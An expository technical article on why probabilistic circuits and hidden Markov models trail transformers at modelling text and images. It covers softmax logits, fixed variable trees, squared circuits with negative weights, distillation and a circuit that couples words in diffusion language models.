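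A transformer computes scores, called logits, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula. With only two internal numbers, a and b, it could give the four tokens the scores a, −a, b and −b. If a is 10 and b is 0, the first token has a probability of over 99.9 per cent. Other values of a and b can make any one of the other three just as likely.

Predicting text often requires such certainty, for instance about the last letter of a long word. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to 128 states on a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. By the same argument, a hidden Markov model with 128 states could ever give a probability of 90 per cent to at most 142 of those tokens.

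They then changed only the last step of each model. A hidden Markov model with logits did about as well as a small transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text, it improved a lot but still did worse than the transformer. A transformer that had to mix probabilities did worse than an ordinary one on all the datasets. Adding logits also roughly doubled the size of the hidden Markov model, which may explain part of its improvement. The two transformers were about the same size, so comparing them gives better evidence of the effect of the last step.

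This limit matters when a model has far fewer states than tokens. Zhang and colleagues' text8 circuit had over half a million states for 27 characters, so something else must explain its remaining gap.

Using logits would also remove the circuit's main advantage, a general fast method for computing the probability of texts with missing words. A program can't sum over a missing earlier word by setting an input node to 1 if later predictions depend on that word through the softmax formula, which divides exponentials. The altered model could still compute the probability of a complete text.

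### A fixed tree

The second cause that Zhao and colleagues identify is the circuit's fixed variable tree. They generated sequences of 32 tokens, made up of 16 random tokens and a copy of each. In one dataset, each copy came immediately after its original, as in "a a b b". In the other, the second half of the sequence repeated the first, as in "a b a b". On each dataset, they trained a transformer and circuits with two different trees. The table gives the average loss per token, where the loss for a token with probability p is −ln p.

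| Data | Tree that pairs neighbours | Tree that pairs distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent copies | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Distant copies | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

The scores are consistent with a vocabulary of 512 tokens, for which random guessing would give a loss of ln 512, or 6.24. Of the 31 tokens after the first, 15 are random, so a perfect model would score 15/31 × 6.24 = 3.02. If the vocabulary is that size, the transformer learned the task perfectly, the matched circuits nearly did, and the mismatched circuits learned nothing useful about copying.

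The wrong tree can require far more hidden states. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the tree first separates the first half of the sequence from the second. The hidden state at that division has to record all 16 tokens, which takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states. If the tree puts each token next to its copy, two states per pair are enough. A transformer doesn't need a structure fixed in advance, because its attention layers can use different earlier positions for each text.

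Real text mixes many patterns, so no tree suits all of it, but the evidence that this explains much of the gap on real text is weak. When Zhao and colleagues restricted transformers to fixed patterns of attention, the loss on the Penn Treebank rose only from 3.82 to 3.83 with one pattern and 3.87 with another.

A circuit can also combine several trees by adding a sum node at the top. The combined circuit stays smooth and decomposable, so it still gives exact answers when readings are missing. However, it no longer supports queries that require multiplying it by another circuit, such as some comparisons between two groups of patients. Zhao and colleagues tried training the parts of these mixtures separately before joining them, and also tried training everything together.

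| Data | Best single tree | Parts trained first | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial mixture of both copying tasks | 6.22 | 5.43 | 6.12 |
| Questions about air travel (UD-ATIS) | 6.98 | 6.78 | 6.76 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.53 | 6.53 | 6.53 |

The Penn Treebank mixture combined nine different trees and gained nothing. A half-and-half mixture needs at most one more bit per sequence than whichever part fits better. On the artificial task, the mixture would therefore have scored about 3.2 if its parts had been as good as the matched circuits in the first experiment. Its structure could represent a much better solution than training found.

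### States that training leaves unused

Shao and Liu measured how much of a circuit's capacity training uses. They took a circuit with a tree of hidden variables, cut the tree at 563 places, and calculated the mutual information across each cut. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the pixels on one side reveal about the pixels on the other. Two coins that always land the same way have a mutual information of one bit.

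All the dependence across a cut has to pass through one hidden variable. A variable with h states can carry at most log₂ h bits, so each doubling of h raises the limit by one bit. But as h grew from 16 to 2,048, the average dependence that the circuits learned rose by only 0.23 bits per doubling, reaching 3.62 bits when the limit was 11. The real images had at least 8.37 bits of dependence on average across the same cuts, according to a neural estimate.

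This suggests that the number of states was not the main limit. It doesn't prove that better training alone would close the gap, because a circuit that could carry 11 bits across one cut may be unable to carry the right information across all cuts at once. A state may also encode details of one side that don't help predict the other.

Shao and Liu prove that training can fail completely from a bad starting point. Suppose both groups in the triage circuit start with the same weights and the same chances of disease, a positive test and a fever. Expectation-maximisation then gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of belonging to each group. Both groups get the same update, so they stay identical, and the circuit never learns that a positive test makes disease more likely. The same happens with ordinary gradient training if it treats the groups alike.

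Random starting values avoid this, but some work better than others. In one training run with 256 states, the probabilities for a typical image became concentrated on a few states within the first 50 updates, less than one pass through the data. The most probable state for each image took much longer to settle. Shao and Liu used early measurements of this process to choose better starting values, and a similar measurement before training to choose a better tree.

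Together, these choices improved the log-probability of an image crop by 9 to 12 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Doubling the number of states from 512 to 1,024 improved it by about 13 nats, so the method is a low-compute alternative to a larger circuit. But on whole images, the method saved only 0.011 bits per dimension, while the gap to the neural model in Zhang and colleagues' table is 0.9 bits per dimension.

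### What small circuits cannot represent

However well it is trained, a small circuit can't represent a distribution that requires a large one. James Martens and Venkatesh Medabalimi showed in 2014 that some distributions allow fast exact inference but need exponentially large circuits if those circuits must be smooth and decomposable. In 2021, Alexis de Colnet and Stefan Mengel compared classes of circuits with different structural rules and, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary, found that several classes can represent some functions with exponentially smaller circuits than others can. The proofs don't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

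Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows how requiring a circuit to follow a single variable tree can make it larger. Suppose two distributions, A and B, each have a small circuit, but no single tree allows small circuits for both. Add a yes-or-no variable S that selects A when it is 1 and B when it is 0. An ordinary decomposable circuit can join the two with one sum node and stay small. If a small circuit with a single tree could also represent the combination, fixing S at 1 would leave a small circuit for A, and fixing it at 0 would leave one for B, both with the same tree. This contradicts the assumption, so no such circuit exists.

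Letting nodes share parts can also make a circuit smaller. *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) shows that some functions have circuits of polynomial size when nodes can share parts, but need more than polynomial size when each part can feed into only one node.

Developers don't need an exact copy of the real distribution, but even a good approximation can be hard to find. John Leland and YooJung Choi studied this problem in a 2025 paper on the hardness of approximating distributions with tractable models. A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose we add a switch to any logical formula, then give equal probability to every solution with the switch on and to one extra case with the switch off and every other variable false. The switch is on at least half the time if the formula has a solution, and always off if it has none.

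If a circuit's probabilities were all within 20 percentage points of the correct ones, one fast query would show whether the formula has a solution. A method that quickly found such a circuit for every formula would therefore quickly solve every problem in NP. This is again a worst case, and hospital records are unlikely to contain logic problems this hard.

### Subtracting probabilities

An ordinary circuit can only add probabilities, which makes some simple patterns awkward to describe. Suppose a hospital has 20 doctors and any combination of them may be off duty, except all 20 at once. Let xᵢ be 1 if doctor i is off duty and 0 otherwise. A function with two components describes the rule:

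c(x) = 1 − x₁x₂…x₂₀

The function is 0 when all 20 doctors are off duty and 1 otherwise. A plain mixture with positive weights needs at least 20 components to represent it. Each component must always keep at least one particular doctor on duty, or it would allow the case where everybody is off. The 20 situations in which exactly one doctor is working therefore all need different components.

With negative weights, a function might produce negative "probabilities". A squared circuit prevents this by using c(x)² and dividing by its total. The total is still easy to compute because the square is a sum of products:

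c(x)² = 1 − 2x₁x₂…x₂₀ + (x₁x₂…x₂₀)²

Summing over all 2²⁰ combinations gives 2²⁰ − 2 + 1 = 1,048,575, the number of permitted combinations. The same expansion lets a program sum over only the doctors whose status is unknown, so queries with missing values remain exact. A computer can multiply a larger circuit by itself only if the circuit is structured-decomposable, and the computation required can grow with the square of the circuit's size.

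Squaring doesn't make a deterministic circuit more expressive. Only one input to each sum is nonzero at a time, so squaring the circuit just squares its weights, which removes the minus signs. The usual exact method for finding the most probable explanation requires a deterministic circuit, so a developer who needs that method can't benefit from subtraction.

Probabilistic generating circuits encode a distribution as a polynomial, and researchers had thought that this encoding made them more expressive. Agarwal and Bläser (2024), in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits*, found that negative weights also explain the power of these circuits. They showed how to turn any such circuit into an ordinary circuit with negative weights and only a polynomial increase in size.

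Squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than ordinary ones, but Wang and Van den Broeck (2024) proved in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* that ordinary circuits can be exponentially smaller than squared ones for some distributions. They propose Inception PCs, which include both kinds as special cases and use complex numbers as weights. Inception PCs did better than either kind on a range of tabular and image datasets.

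A circuit that is more expressive in theory doesn't always score better. When Zhang and colleagues reran an earlier squared circuit on text8, it needed 3.17 bits per character, about twice as many as their own circuit with positive weights. The squared circuit was much smaller, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of squaring, but it shows how much a circuit's size and training matter.

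### Learning from neural networks

A neural network can help train a circuit. In latent variable distillation, a method from 2023, a neural model first turns each training example into a list of features. The method then groups examples with similar features, and these groups provide the circuit's initial hidden states. Ordinary training follows. The finished circuit contains no neural network, so it answers the same queries as any other circuit with its structure.

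Distillation was an important advance, but simpler approaches have caught up. Two kinds of distilled circuit scored 4.39 and 4.06 bits per dimension (lower is better) on 32 × 32 images with a slightly lossy colour conversion. Zhang and colleagues' circuit reached 4.01 without a teacher. In Shao and Liu's tests, distillation changed the result by −1.3 to +2.6 nats per crop compared with equal starting weights, and their selected random starts did better at every size.

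The hidden Markov models that steer language models also come from distillation. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a neural network to process the text so far and a hidden Markov model to represent the continuation. The network consistently improved perplexity, mostly for short continuations, because the first few words depend most on what came before. A Monarch model with 16,384 states was not significantly better than an ordinary one with 1,024 states that needed about as much computation, so the advantage of Monarch matrices on text8 doesn't hold for every task.

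This hybrid gives exact probabilities for the continuation under its own model, even when some future words are unknown. It can't sum efficiently over an unknown word in the text so far, because the neural network takes that word as input.

### Weights that depend on the input

Many researchers have tried to make circuits more flexible by letting the weights at a sum node depend on the data. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, explain that some of these designs limit which variables can be summed over. Conditional sum-product networks compute their weights from a set of observed features, so they can answer exact queries about the other variables but can't sum over missing features. Sum-product-quotient networks can sum only over sets of variables that fit a particular order. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* describes a model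 that also loses general marginalisation, because neural networks set its weights according to variables earlier in an order.

Sidheekh and Natarajan use a different part of the circuit for each region of the data, and assign each input to the region with the nearest centre. For example, if two readings, x and y, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the centres are at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the boundary between the regions is the diagonal line x + y = 1. The range of x that belongs to the first region depends on y, so the program can't calculate the integrals over x and y separately, which decomposability requires it to do.

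One solution is to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability. The square from 0 to 0.5 in both directions fits inside the first region and has an area of 0.25. The smallest upright rectangle around the region is the whole unit square, which has an area of 1. The true probability, 0.5, lies between these bounds. A circuit can calculate both quickly, and smaller boxes would tighten them, but a doctor who needs a precise probability would still get only a range.

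The other solution is to choose regions defined by a separate condition on each variable. The program can then check x and y separately, and inference is exact again. Upright boxes work, but it may take many of them to follow a slanted boundary closely.

### A circuit inside a diffusion language model

A circuit can also supply the dependence between words that some neural models lack. Many diffusion language models start with blanks and fill in several at once, choosing each word independently. Suppose the text is "He is from" followed by two blanks. For the first blank, the network gives "San" a probability of 60 per cent and "New" 40 per cent. For the second, it gives "Diego" 60 per cent and "York" 40 per cent. It would then write "San York" or "New Diego" 48 per cent of the time.

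Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, multiply the network's probabilities by those of a circuit. The method is called CoDD. If the circuit gives "San Diego" and "New York" 49 per cent each, and the two mistakes 1 per cent each, the result is:

| Phrase | Network alone | Circuit | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 36% | 49% | 68% |
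| New York | 16% | 49% | 30% |
| San York | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| New Diego | 24% | 1% | 1% |

The computer finds the total for rescaling in one pass through the circuit, after it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each word at the input nodes and adds up the products. The calculation is exact, but the rescaled product may not be the distribution that the language model would have produced one word at a time. In this example, the probability of "San" rises from 60 to 69 per cent although the network has received no new information about where he is from.

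The circuit is a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states that covers 32 tokens at a time. Li and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and trained the circuit in about three GPU hours. They tested it with LLaDA and Dream, diffusion language models with eight and seven billion parameters. The circuit improved the results in most settings, and sampling directly from the combined distribution added 3 to 13 per cent to the running time.

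The improvement was largest when the model had to fill in many words at once. With 64 steps, the circuit raised Dream's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 34 to 56 per cent. That was 16 points above the best method without a circuit, which used a different rule for choosing which blanks to fill first. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the circuit raised accuracy from 8 to 11 per cent with the same number of steps, but that other method alone reached 26 per cent.

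The circuit made predictions worse when at least 80 per cent of the words were missing. Li and colleagues suggest that a single fixed circuit can't represent both the broad structure of an almost blank text and the close links between neighbouring words in a nearly finished one. They therefore use the circuit only after the model has filled in enough words.

Within its window, and given the network's current output, CoDD can compute exact joint probabilities, sum over blanks and draw exact samples. Developers usually want to sharpen the distribution before sampling to favour the most likely words, but this step is only approximate because rescaling a sharpened circuit is #P-hard. The exact queries also don't cover words the network has already read, or the probability of a complete text generated over many steps.
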